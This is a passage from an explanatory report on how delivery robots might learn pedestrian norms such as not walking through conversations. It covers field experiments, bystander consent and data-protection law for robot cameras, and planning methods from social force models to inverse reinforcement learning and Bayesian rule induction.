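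The results are odds ratios. The odds of walking through are the probability that someone does so divided by the probability that they don't. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds halved.

| What the actors did | Compared with | Odds ratio for walking through |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at each other | Looked at their phones | 0.34 |
| Talked while looking at their phones | Kept silent while looking at their phones | 0.51 |
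| Stood 1.5 metres apart | Stood 3 metres apart | 0.06 |
| Stood face to face | Each stood turned 45 degrees away | 0.17 |
| Stood face to face | Stood back to back | 0.03 |
| Read an information sign | Looked at a phone in front of the sign | 0.22 |
| Looked at a mural | Looked at a phone in front of the mural | 0.86 (could be chance) |

An odds ratio of 0.06 means that the odds of someone walking between the actors were about a seventeenth as high at 1.5 metres as at 3 metres. The probability fell by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people would walk through at 3 metres. If half would, the odds fall from 1 to 0.06, a probability of about 6%. If 90% would, the odds fall from 9 to 0.54, a probability of about 35%. The spacing effect is very large in either case. Some of it may be practical, because a wider gap is easier to walk through, but it may also be harder to tell that people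 so far apart are together.

Pedestrians evidently combined several cues. Whether the actors were talking made a difference when they were looking at their phones, but not measurably when they were looking at each other, perhaps because that already showed they were together. When the actors were turned 45 degrees away, pedestrians who approached them head-on were much less likely to walk between them than those who came from behind. A robot's camera would also record different evidence depending on the direction from which the robot approached.

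Walkers seem to have considered what they would interrupt. Comparing the sign with the mural helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people merely dislike walking through someone's line of sight. An actor looking at the mural was also looking across the path, but this made little difference to walkers. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that a reader needs to stand close to a sign and a passer-by can easily block it, whereas a large mural is visible from many places.

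The fourth experiment provides the clearest comparison. Ninety-nine students thought they were taking part in a memory study. They walked to a mural, memorised it, and walked back through an outdoor hallway. At the entrance, some found two women facing each other about 1.5 metres apart, some found two chairs in the same places, and some found nothing. All 22 students who found the chairs walked between them, and all 26 who found nothing walked through the same space. Only 6 of the 51 who found the women walked between them.

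The two lamp posts in the coffee example are like the chairs. The gap was the same width in each case and only the people made it impolite to use, so a planner that only measures gaps cannot learn the rule. Pooling the data would also hide the rule, because 54 of the 99 students across all three groups took the gap, and that rate doesn't describe what they did with either chairs or conversations. An engineer who keeps the cases separate can use the rate for conversations, 6 out of 51, to set a penalty in the planner.

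The students also changed course early, on average almost 9 metres before reaching the women, although individuals varied widely. At a normal walking pace that is six or seven seconds ahead, so a robot that compares paths only for the next three or four seconds would still be heading for the conversation when most people had already turned.

This is good evidence of a rule, but it comes from one American campus and does not show that the rule meets all of Bicchieri's definition. People clearly responded to other people's conversations, but the experiments did not measure whether they expected others to do the same, or to disapprove if they did not. The most natural explanation is that they considered it rude not to.

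### Why frequency is not the norm

In the second experiment, the odds that a pedestrian would break the rule and walk between the actors were 2.8 times as high if somebody else had done so in the previous five seconds. Terwilliger and colleagues allowed for crowding and for the time within the hour, since students all hurry at once between classes.

In one half-minute of film, the actors stood 3 metres apart and stared at each other in silence. The first 22 pedestrians walked round them. Then a group of three walked through, although the actors had not changed what they were doing, and most of the 19 people behind the group did the same. A system trained on the first part of the film would learn that walking between the actors was strictly prohibited, while one trained on the second part would learn that it was normal.

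Bicchieri's account can explain this. People prefer to follow a norm if enough others follow it, and the three walkers changed what those behind them expected others to do, without necessarily changing anyone's view of what people ought to do. The later walkers may instead have decided that the actors weren't really together, and so still accepted the rule but thought it didn't apply. People would walk through equally often in both cases.

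Inattention also affects the count. Pedestrians using their phones had twice the odds of walking through, probably because some of them did not notice the actors in time. An engineer who counted their behaviour as evidence against the norm would set the penalty too low.

A robot that learns norms from how often people do something can also learn their unfair habits. In the first experiment, the odds of pedestrians walking through a conversation were about twice as high for two women as for two men. The third experiment found no such difference, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, a robot that copied these pedestrians would interrupt women more often, even if nobody programmed it to.

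If people copy robots as they copy each other, which these experiments did not test, a robot that cut through a conversation could lead pedestrians to do the same. New recordings would then show more people walking through, and a system that learned from them would treat the conversation as even less important. A robot that went round could also encourage others to go round.

### Queues, companions and people at work

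There is less evidence on other shared spaces. People in a queue usually face someone's back, so a robot that recognises groups only when people face each other could miss the queue. People in the airport café queue moved apart for a robot, but this does not show that they thought cutting through was acceptable.

People walking together have a claim to the space between them, and that space moves with them. Keeping a steady distance from each other is one visible sign that people are together, and Wojcikiewicz and colleagues used it to remove likely companions from their measurements. They acknowledge that this also removes strangers when one follows the other for a while. Companions may also separate for a moment, like the couple in the English film who fell into single file at a lamp post, and a robot should not conclude that they are strangers.

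The closest experimental evidence for temporary work sites comes from the actor reading the sign. It suggests that people leave room between a person and something he is busy with, which would include a window cleaner and his window. But Terwilliger and colleagues did not test people at work, and the cleaner also needs room to move his ladder and step back. He needs this space only until he packs up, so a robot that stored the detour on its map would keep avoiding that piece of pavement after he had left.

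| Norm | Visible cue | How it varies | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave strangers enough room | The gap between bodies, the way people face, and the speed of approach | By country and over time; people manage less in crowds and leave more around fast robots | Strong that distances vary; weak on the right figure for a particular pavement |
| Pass on the usual side | The side people choose when they meet head-on | By country, and not always in line with driving rules | Fairly strong that walkers in one place favour the same side; patchy on which side that is in each country, and indirect on how the preference arose |
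| Do not walk through a conversation | People close together who face each other, look at each other or talk | Weaker when people stand far apart or others have just walked through | Strong, but from one American campus |
| Do not pass between a reader and a sign | A person near the sign, looking at it | Little or no effect for a large mural | Moderate, from one experiment |
| Do not cut through a queue | People lined up towards a counter or door | Not measured | Weak, from a filmed encounter |
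| Do not split up people walking together | People keeping pace at a steady distance | Companions may briefly separate where space is tight | Moderate, from sociologists' observations |
| Keep clear of people at work | Tools, ladders, cones, and where the worker is looking | Ends when the work does | Weak, from filmed encounters and the experiment with the sign |

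## Gathering data from people who have not been asked

To estimate how much any of these norms matters, researchers need recordings of many more encounters, and most of the people in them will be strangers who never volunteered. Researchers normally rely on informed consent, meaning that a person learns what a study involves and agrees before it begins, but this rarely works on a street.

### Why individual consent fails

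Terwilliger and colleagues did not ask the pedestrians for consent in their first three experiments, because asking would have meant stopping them. If 300 people pass the café in an hour and a researcher needs two minutes to explain the study to each, every hour of film would require ten hours of explaining, and the people listening would block the pavement. Pedestrians who have just heard that the study is about where they walk may also walk differently.

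A notice takes less time but can change who turns up. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins that hidden researchers steered around New York plazas. The researchers put up no flyers, since flyers might keep some people away and attract others who came only for the robots.

Asking people for consent afterwards does not affect their behaviour, but it can distort the sample. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports that, in the same project, people who agreed to an interview usually liked the robots, while those who disliked them tended to leave or refuse. Suppose 100 people meet a robot and 40 of them resent it. If 80% of the contented people and 25% of the resentful ones let the researchers use the film, 48 contented and 10 resentful people remain. The resentful share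 falls from 40% to about 17%, so a system trained on the film would learn from a group much friendlier to the robot than the people who actually met it.

One person's refusal can also mean losing other people's data. If one of two people talking outside a shop refuses, the researchers lose the data on the whole conversation and on everyone who walked around the pair.

### Whose permission researchers rely on

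Researchers usually turn to somebody else for permission, often an ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board.

| Study | Whose permission the team relied on | What the team asked or told bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Walking round conversations, San Diego | The university's review board | Nothing in the first three experiments; all 99 students in the fourth gave consent |
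| Delivery robots in two English towns | A University of Nottingham ethics committee | Carried information sheets in case anyone asked |
| Robotic rubbish bins, New York | Cornell's review board and the business district that manages the plaza | Asked people who had actively interacted with a robot, afterwards |
| Cleaning robots at a European airport | The airport authority | Wore signs saying that they were recording for research |

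The New York team described the conditions under which American rules allow researchers to change the usual consent procedure. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, it must be impractical to carry out without the change, and the change must not harm participants' rights or welfare. The team recorded people's spoken consent because a signed form would have been the only record linking them to the study. It did not seek consent from people who merely passed by, and called those encounters trivial, though it acknowledged that hiding the operators could count as deception.

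That reasoning is convincing for a record of where people walked. It is weaker for the sound, because the camera on each bin recorded audio from all around it, and people sit and talk in the plaza. Two more cameras, high on a café wall, went mostly unnoticed.

Brown and colleagues did not need a review board's approval for their airport research, because neither their university nor the country required it outside biomedicine. They reviewed the ethics themselves and followed professional guidelines and national data-protection law. The cleaning staff who guided them gave consent. The team turned the camera away from anyone who looked uncomfortable and blurred faces in the published clips. Nobody asked them to delete anything, though people hurrying to a flight have little time to object.

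The researchers who filmed delivery robots in England kept their cameras on the robots, avoided children, and stopped filming when a robot reached its customer. The customer therefore had more privacy than the window cleaner, although only the customer had chosen to deal with the robot.

Both the San Diego and airport teams noted that security cameras already covered the places they filmed. This suggests people there expected cameras, but people who accept filming to deter theft have not agreed to a study of how they walk. Even the students who gave consent in San Diego did not know that the researchers were measuring whether they would interrupt a conversation.

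### What anonymising the film removes

Researchers can also protect people after filming them. The eight teams behind the ACME dataset of robots and pedestrians each had to follow their own institution's privacy rules before releasing images. Marpally and colleagues describe three levels of anonymisation.

| Level | Institutions | Film from the robots | What a norm learner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
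| None | George Mason and Carnegie Mellon (US) | 5 hours | Nothing |
| Faces blurred | National University of Singapore, Michigan (US), Keio (Japan) | 11 hours | Gaze and facial expression |
| Whole bodies masked | Extremadura (Spain), Bonn (Germany), Miraikan museum (Japan) | 13 hours | Gaze, expression, clothing and fine hand movements |

Distance and passing side can be measured at all three levels because they depend on where people are. Gaze can't, which matters because pedestrians in San Diego were much less likely to walk between two people who were looking at each other. Masking a whole body can also hide the uniform or hand movements that show someone is at work.

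To make up for some of the detail lost in anonymising pedestrians, the ACME teams released a box around each one, an outline, and keypoints, which are estimated positions of body parts. Keypoints can show roughly which way someone is facing, but not whether they are glancing at the robot or at the person beside it. Software produced these estimates, so they contain errors that nobody can check against the masked image.

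The privacy rules also affect which country's norms a system can learn. Faces are visible only in the footage from two American universities, about a sixth of the total. A system that learned from ACME's images how gaze matters would therefore learn it only from people filmed in the United States, even if the rest of its training data came from many countries.

### What the law requires of a company

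A research team films for a few hours to answer a particular question, whereas a delivery company's robots record whenever they drive, and the company may later find new uses for the footage. The company doesn't have to involve an ethics committee, so bystanders depend mainly on data-protection law.

In the EU that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the rules for cameras in *Video devices & data protection* (2026). A company needs a legal basis for filming, and consent is rarely practical because everyone in view would have to give it. Companies mostly rely on "legitimate interest" instead, which involves three questions.

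- Does the company have a lawful, clearly stated interest that exists now and isn't hypothetical?
- Is the filming strictly necessary, or would something less intrusive work?
- Do the interests and rights of the people filmed outweigh the company's interest, given what they would reasonably expect?

The coffee robot's use of a camera to avoid the window cleaner's ladder should easily pass the test. Keeping the footage to train a later model is harder to justify. The company could well have a legitimate interest in making its robots more considerate, but it can learn passing distances from people's paths without storing their faces. A plan to keep everything in case it proves useful would fail the test's first question.

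The company must also tell people about the filming. The EDPB recommends a sign at eye level that people see before they enter the filmed area, with fuller details elsewhere. This is easier in a shop doorway than on a knee-high robot, because the robot is below eye level and the filmed area moves with it. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) describes a case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm whose body cameras recorded throughout each shift and overwrote the film after a short time unless somebody saved it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in that case, in December 2025, that observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing to provide it. They must therefore get certain information immediately, though a sign can carry the most important part. The ruling does not bind British courts, but a robot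 operator in the EU would find it difficult to argue that it can inform passers-by later.

People can ask the company for a copy of footage that shows them, or ask it to erase the footage. A company that systematically monitors public places on a large scale must assess the risks in writing, and this probably applies to a company running a city-wide fleet. The rules are stricter if the robot recognises faces. According to the law firm CMS in *Data protection and Physical AI*, detecting that somebody is there so that the robot can brake generally does not count as processing sensitive biometric data. National rules can add further requirements, as the EDPB noted in a 2025 letter about cameras in cars.

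California's Consumer Privacy Act puts more weight on notice. A company must tell people, at or before collection, what kinds of personal information it collects, why, and how long it will keep them, but it does not have to establish a legitimate interest before it films. Californians can ask to see or delete the information and can opt out of its sale. The Act covers only companies that are large enough or trade heavily in personal data, so a small robot operator may be exempt. It also excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public. A company might argue that this includes how someone looks and moves on a pavement, but the exclusion does not cover biometric information collected without the person's knowledge.

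### What operators tell passers-by

Starship, whose robots appear in the Arizona and English studies, describes how it uses their cameras in its *Privacy Policy* (2025). The robots record video but not sound as they travel, and the company may upload selected parts for mapping, software testing, incident analysis and "ongoing safety improvement". It deletes recordings on the robot within 30 days and most uploaded images after 90, but may keep a small minority longer. To avoid identifying people, it uses measures such as low resolution, obscured images and cameras that show only knee level and below.

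Starship relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for film in which somebody might be identifiable. The policy does not mention training models, and a passer-by can't tell whether "safety improvement" includes it. The retention periods are much longer than the few days that the EDPB considers enough for detecting vandalism. Mapping and testing may need more time, but Starship does not explain why they need 90 days.

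Much of Starship's privacy policy assumes that the reader is a customer. Using the service counts as consent, and the button for deleting data is in the app. A passer-by can email instead, but Starship may ask her to prove who she is, so she might have to give her name to a company that had no other way of knowing it.

Serve Robotics, an American operator, is more open about training. The secondary purposes in its *Privacy Policy* include training AI models and "human movement modeling for various applications". The company also warns that police may obtain its video and audio recordings through legal process, and they have obtained video this way. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Serve reported an attempted robot theft in Hollywood and the police asked for the footage (*Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*).

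### Is being visible a form of agreement?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why an operator can't assume that people on a street have accepted being watched just because they know others can see them. *For You, Not for Everyone* summarises the theory as holding that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its context. The same fact can be harmless if one person has it and intrusive if another does. Whether a flow fits depends on who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

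Passers-by see a window cleaner for a few seconds, he can see them too, and most of them soon forget him. If a robot records him every morning, a company he has never dealt with receives a lasting record of where he works and when. The company can copy the record, search it, or use it to design a product. He accepted being seen by passers-by, but that is very weak evidence that he would accept being recorded and having the record used in these ways.

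The cleaner does not consent just by being near a robot with a sign on it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that for consent to be meaningful, people must understand the information they are given and be able to act on it. They mainly discuss users of robots that imitate human social behaviour, but the point applies even more strongly on a pavement, where the cleaner can't negotiate with the robot and can refuse only by no longer working there. They also draw on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which limits what people may do to others who never consented to the consequences. Businesses that create a risk can have a duty to protect people from it. This suggests making the operator responsible for limiting the data instead of expecting passers-by to protect themselves.

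The best defence of learning from bystanders without their consent is that people learn manners in much the same way. A newcomer to a town watches strangers queue and pass each other, and nobody thinks she needs their permission. Bystanders can also benefit from a robot that has learned to go around people who are talking, and a robot trained only on volunteers may serve everyone else badly. The rule it learns need not identify anyone. For example, a record of the share of students who walked through a conversation does not have to include who they were.

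This reply justifies collecting some data without individual consent. Contextual integrity can also allow it, since a new flow of information may be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the place where it arises. But the justification extends only as far as the benefit. It covers recording paths and postures to make robots more considerate on that street, but not keeping recognisable faces for "various applications", which a person learning to queue there doesn't do.

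### Workable safeguards

Operators can do much of this before the first delivery. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) includes planning for data protection and storage before a deployment and supporting members of the public during it.

Signs should go on every side of the robot and at the main entrances to the area where it works. People in New York had many questions about the camera on the bins, such as whether it was recording and who could see the video. Bu and colleagues suggest icons that show what happens to video after it is recorded, much as the recycling symbol does for waste. One icon could mean that the robot uses the camera only to steer, and another that the company uses the video for training. The operator of a permanent fleet can also wait a few weeks before collecting training data, so that people get used to the signs. The signs should then distort people's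 behaviour less than they would in a short study.

The robot can do much of the processing itself. The robot tutor in *For You, Not for Everyone* analysed its camera images locally and cleared the learner's profile after the task. A delivery robot could similarly work out each person's path, speed and the direction they are facing, save those numbers, and discard the images. But nobody could later check whether the software had mistaken a queue for strangers who happened to be standing in a row. To allow such checks, the operator could keep a small random sample of footage, blur faces wherever gaze isn't needed, and let only a few specified people see it.

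The robot should overwrite the remaining film within a few days unless there has been an incident. Any clips chosen for training need their own deletion date. According to a JD Supra summary of the EDPB's guidance, irreversible blurring counts as erasing the personal data it removes. But the window cleaner's regular customers might still recognise him in blurred film by his ladder and his usual shop.

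Each robot should also display its ID number in large print, with a phone number and an email address that people can use without the app. If someone gives the robot's number, the street and the time, these details can help the company find the right clip without a face search. The company should wait at least two weeks before training on a clip, because it can easily delete a recording but would struggle to remove what a model has learned from it.

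## Working out how much a norm weighs from the paths people choose

A planner can use recordings of pedestrians only after someone turns them into numbers. In the coffee example, a guessed penalty of 5 was enough to send the robot round the two people talking. Engineers have long guessed such penalties, but they can also estimate them from the paths people choose, or use those paths to work out the rule itself.

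### Setting the weights by hand

A hand-written cost function starts with the length of a path and adds penalties:

cost = length + *a* × closeness + *b* × groups crossed + *c* × people passed on the wrong side.

Length is in metres, and closeness rises as the path gets nearer to people. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how many extra metres the robot will travel to avoid what each one penalises. If *b* is 5, the robot will go up to five metres out of its way to avoid driving between two people.

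Changing one weight can alter behaviour that seems unrelated. Suppose the straight path is 7 metres long and cuts through the conversation, while the path by the kerb is 8 metres long and passes an oncoming pedestrian on the wrong side. With *b* at 5, *c* at 2 and closeness ignored, the straight path totals 7 + 5 = 12 and the kerb path totals 8 + 2 = 10, so the robot takes the kerb path because its total is lower. If people then complain about robots passing on the wrong side and an engineer raises *c* to 5, the kerb path's total rises to 13 and the robot starts driving through the conversation instead.

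Researchers still write cost functions this way. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for keeping clear of people, not coming up directly behind them, passing on the locally customary side, giving way to oncoming people, not cutting in front of people, and not splitting groups. The distances are based on Hall's zones, so the space the robot tries to leave can range from about 0.5 to 3.7 metres. Using these zones is better than inventing the numbers, but they are only a rough guide for a robot that is just passing by.

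These formulas go back to a model from physics. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe a pedestrian as if forces were pushing her around. One force restores the speed and direction she wants:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) ÷ *τ*.

Helbing and Molnár set *τ* to half a second, so the pedestrian soon regains her pace after an interruption. Other forces push her away from people and walls, and friends or shop windows can attract her. The model adds all these forces to get her movement. They stress that the forces represent her own motivation to move, and that nothing outside her is really pushing.

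With their values, a person standing still at a distance of *d* metres pushes a walker away at 7 × exp(−*d*/0.3) metres per second squared. That is about 0.25 at one metre and 1.3 at half a metre. People outside the walker's field of view have half the effect.

Helbing and Molnár simulated crowds on a walkway. The walkers formed lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns going through, although the model has no rule about lanes or turns. Orderly behaviour on a pavement therefore does not prove that people are following a norm.

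The model also has no term for a conversation. Suppose two people stand talking 1.5 metres apart and a walker heads for the midpoint between them. Their sideways pushes cancel, and their backward pushes slow her by at most 0.2 metres per second, so she walks straight between them.

### Why a cautious robot stops in a crowd

Any penalty for getting close to people depends on a forecast of where they will be. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains how a reasonable forecast can leave a robot unable to move. He and Andreas Krause had called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

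The planner forecasts each person's path separately, from how that person is moving now. The forecast becomes less certain further into the future, so the area each person might occupy grows. The planner avoids paths that cross any of these areas, which leaves some path open in a sparse crowd. When the crowd is dense, the areas cover the whole floor, so every path looks unsafe and the robot stops or makes a long and possibly dangerous detour.

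Trautman shows that even perfect forecasts can fail to solve this problem. Suppose a couple are walking side by side along the middle of the 1.8-metre pavement. Each is 50 centimetres wide and they are 20 centimetres apart, which leaves 30 centimetres on either side for a robot that needs 55. A forecast that they will carry on side by side is correct as long as the robot stays away. If it approached, they would probably move into single file, as the couple at the lamp post did. The planner stops the robot because its forecast leaves out how people would react to it.

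Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. His model starts from the separate forecasts and multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/2*h*²).

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* is about how close pedestrians come when they pass, and *α* is slightly below 1. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place and almost 1 when they are three times *h* apart. Combinations in which people collide therefore become very unlikely.

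Suppose the robot and a pedestrian meet and one of them has to move over. Judged separately, each has a 70% chance of keeping to their line and a 30% chance of moving over. Both would keep to their line 49% of the time, but the factor cuts this to about 0.5%. Once the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, the chance that the pedestrian moves over rises from 30% to 58%. The planner picks the most probable combination and carries out the robot's part of it. The robot can now proceed, partly because its plan relies on her moving over.

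*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which a robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot whenever it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% |
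| Joint forecast, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecast, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The joint forecast made more difference than the better guess about each person's destination. The planner with separate forecasts tended to keep close to the walls, where it had little room for error. A simpler planner that slowed down for anyone in its way had no unsafe runs, but it couldn't get through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre.

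Trautman and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that the robot "elicited cooperation", meaning that people made room for it. They measured safety and travel time but not how far the diners stepped aside, so we don't know how much the diners had to accommodate the robot to produce the better figures.

Trautman was aware of the danger and rejects a model in which people give way to whatever the robot does, because it would produce an "obnoxious robot". His joint forecast gives the robot and the people equal standing. If someone refuses to move, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that she will, but by then the robot is already close to her.

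Equal standing in the formula also does not guarantee that the two share the effort equally. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) points out that in models of this kind, uncertainty about where a person will walk can be read as how far she will make room. If the pedestrian in the example is harder to predict, with a 50% chance of moving over, the most probable combination is that she moves and the robot keeps going. A child or someone with an unsteady walk could therefore be expected to give way because their movements are hard to predict.

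*Frozone* (2020) identifies which pedestrians could cause the robot to freeze, marks the zone where that would happen, and steers the robot away from it. This relies less on people moving aside, but the robot needs somewhere else to go, and a narrow pavement may not have room.

### Estimating a weight from what people did

Inverse reinforcement learning means working back from observed choices to the costs or rewards that would explain them. This is difficult because many costs can explain the same choices, as Kathuria, Liu and colleagues note in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For example, if every path had zero cost, all paths would be equally good and any behaviour would fit.

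The maximum-entropy version settles on one answer. It looks for probabilities that reproduce the averages in the recordings, such as how often people walk through groups, and that are otherwise as evenly spread as possible. This avoids assuming anything the recordings don't show. When the cost is a weighted sum of penalties, the result is

probability of a path = exp(−cost) ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cheaper paths are more likely, but people sometimes take dearer ones. Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

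To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and calculates how often walkers with those weights would cut through groups. If they would do so more often than the people in the recordings did, it raises the penalty for doing so and tries again until the two rates match.

The experiment in which students walked back from a mural is simple enough to do by hand. Let walking through an empty gap cost nothing, let *D* be the cost of the detour, and let *I* be the cost of walking between two people. Of the 51 students who found two women facing each other, 45 went round and 6 walked between them, so

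45/6 = exp(−*D*) ÷ exp(−*I*) = exp(*I* − *D*)

*I* − *D* = ln(45/6) ≈ 2.0.

For these students, intruding was about 2 units worse than taking the detour. With only 51 students, the true difference could reasonably be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8.

A planner needs *I* itself, which can't be calculated without *D*. The 48 students who found two chairs or nothing all went straight through. This shows that the detour was unattractive but not how unattractive, since nobody would take it whether *D* was 10 or 50. The data rule out only small values. By the same rule as for collisions, seeing no detours among 48 students makes it unlikely that more than about 6% of such students would go round. *D* is therefore at least about 2.7, and if the difference of 2.0 is right, *I* is at least about 4.7.

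Terwilliger and colleagues dealt with this by adding prior assumptions to their statistical model. They estimated that the odds of walking between the chairs were about 1,050 times the odds of walking between the women, which would make *I* about 7.0. But their 95% interval corresponds to values of *I* from 2.8 to 9.8.

Sending more students down the same hallway would improve the estimate slowly, because hardly anyone detours around an empty gap. A better design would make the detour so short that some people take it anyway. The experiment on body orientation came closer to this, because it also recorded ordinary traffic on the path without actors. When two women stood face to face 3 metres apart, the odds of walking between them were 1/62 of the odds when the space was empty. *D* is the same in both cases and cancels, so *I* is ln(62), or about 4.1, with a likely range of 3.0 to 5.3.

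To use this figure, an engineer also has to know how many units a second is worth. That requires recordings of people choosing between routes of different lengths with nobody in the way. Suppose 20% of them took a route that was one second longer. A second would then be worth ln(80/20), or about 1.4 units, and the penalty for walking between two people would equal about three seconds. The coffee robot would therefore take the two-second detour by the kerb. It would do so more consistently than the students, who sometimes lapse, because a planner always chooses the path with the lowest total penalty. But if the detour took four seconds, the robot would drive between the people talking every time.

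Other cues convert in the same way. When the actors looked at each other instead of their phones, the penalty for walking between them rose by about 1.1 units. When they talked while looking at their phones, it rose by about 0.7. A weighted sum would give 1.8 units for an ordinary conversation, in which people do both, but the two cues overlap, and pedestrians behaved as if the total were only about 0.9.

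None of these figures shows why people went round, and fear or habit could produce the same numbers as respect for a norm.

### Learning many weights at once

On a real pavement, several penalties apply at once and everyone is adjusting to everyone else. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) produced a classic solution to this problem in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had found that the social force model simulates crowds well but predicts individuals less well, particularly when people dodge each other.

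Their model scores the paths of everyone in an encounter together. Some of its penalties depend on the exact path, such as those for travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to people and walls. Others depend on discrete choices, such as whether two people pass on the left or the right, because one cannot be gradually changed into the other without a collision. The model therefore first assigns a probability to each combination of these choices, then to the exact paths within it.

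This lets a model learn from recordings which side people in a given place pass each other on. It also lets the model detect when someone walks through a group, because that person passes one member on the left and another on the right. The model can learn a weight for this if other software has already identified who belongs to the group.

In a test, observers judged the model's paths more humanlike than those of other methods. The team also ran the model on a real robot in an office with people around. The model can learn from someone steering the robot by remote control too, which is useful when the robot should not behave exactly like a pedestrian.

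The method can consider only the most likely combinations, because their number grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles. It also assumes that everyone acts to help the whole group reach their destinations as comfortably as possible. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation. It is also doubtful for a delivery robot, because its operator benefits when other people give up time to let it pass.

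Later work mostly replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn that cues overlap, as gaze and talk do. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, trained one on a large open dataset of pedestrians in an uncontrolled setting. Kathuria and colleagues used only 15 demonstrations, in which people steered a simulated robot through a narrow crossing while someone came the other way. Their network uses an overhead image and the paths so far to score every square of the floor. The simulated robot learned to wait for the other person and avoid a deadlock.

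A network like this is more flexible but no longer has a separate number for each norm. If the robot cuts through a conversation, an engineer can't look up the penalty for doing so and raise it. Sparse data can also make the scores erratic. After Kathuria and colleagues added artificial variations to their 15 demonstrations, neighbouring squares sometimes had very different scores for no good reason, and they had to add a correction to smooth the scores.

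Other researchers have changed the source of the evidence. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) argues that the maximum-entropy method was designed for a single decision-maker, and adapts it to crowds in which many people choose at once. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues had test subjects correct a robot by pushing on its force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass. This gives direct evidence of what people want from a robot, whereas recordings of pedestrians show only how they treat each other. But it comes from people who agreed to take part and were willing to touch the machine.

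Schaible and colleagues have gone back to controls that people can interpret. They used their hand-written cost function to generate example paths, then trained a model to produce similar ones. After training, the operator can adjust four settings: how much space to leave, which side to pass on, how readily to yield, and how much to defer to groups. The robot can therefore be more cautious in a care home than in a busy station without retraining. The operator, rather than the engineer, now has to decide how much each norm weighs.

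### Learning a rule instead of a weight

People usually think of norms as rules, such as "you shouldn't walk between people who are talking", rather than as exchange rates. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that learn rules of roughly this form.

Their agents live in a simulated orchard and earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or the river gets dirty. Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, nobody may take apples from someone else's territory, and agents in the cleaner role must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer has to work out these rules by watching for 300 steps. It can see the whole orchard and everything the others do, and it has a list of 68 possible rules.

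The newcomer assumes that the others share a set of rules and know them. For each rule on the list, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if they were pursuing their own interests and obeying that rule. It then applies Bayes' theorem:

new belief in the rule ∝ old belief × probability of the actions if the rule holds.

The newcomer learns most when an agent appears to sacrifice something, for example by passing up an easy apple. That choice would be odd if the agent cared only about apples, but it makes sense if the apple belongs to someone else.

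The same calculation works on a pavement. Suppose a robot initially gives a 2% probability to the rule that people here walk round conversations. Suppose also that 88% of people go round if the rule holds, as in the mural experiment, and 5% do if it doesn't. Each detour the robot sees then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 18. The probability rises to 26% after one detour, 86% after two and 99% after three. If the next person walks straight through, it falls only to 93%. But the calculation treats each person's choice as independent evidence, so these probabilities would be too high if the second and third walkers were just following the first.

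In the simulations, the newcomer learned most of the five rules within the 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps needed by methods that learn from punishment without a model of rules. The agents also gathered more apples in total when the rules were in force, and far fewer fields dried out.

But the newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which is roughly four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others were accidents. For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Similarly, if roadworks blocked one side of the street for the whole recording period, a pavement robot might conclude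 that walking there was forbidden because nobody did it.

It also missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer was only about 40% confident that the rule existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people recognise many duties that are hard to fulfil, and that a better learner would distinguish failing to meet a duty from having none. The same problem could arise on a crowded pavement, where people who think they should leave more room for a wheelchair may not be able to.

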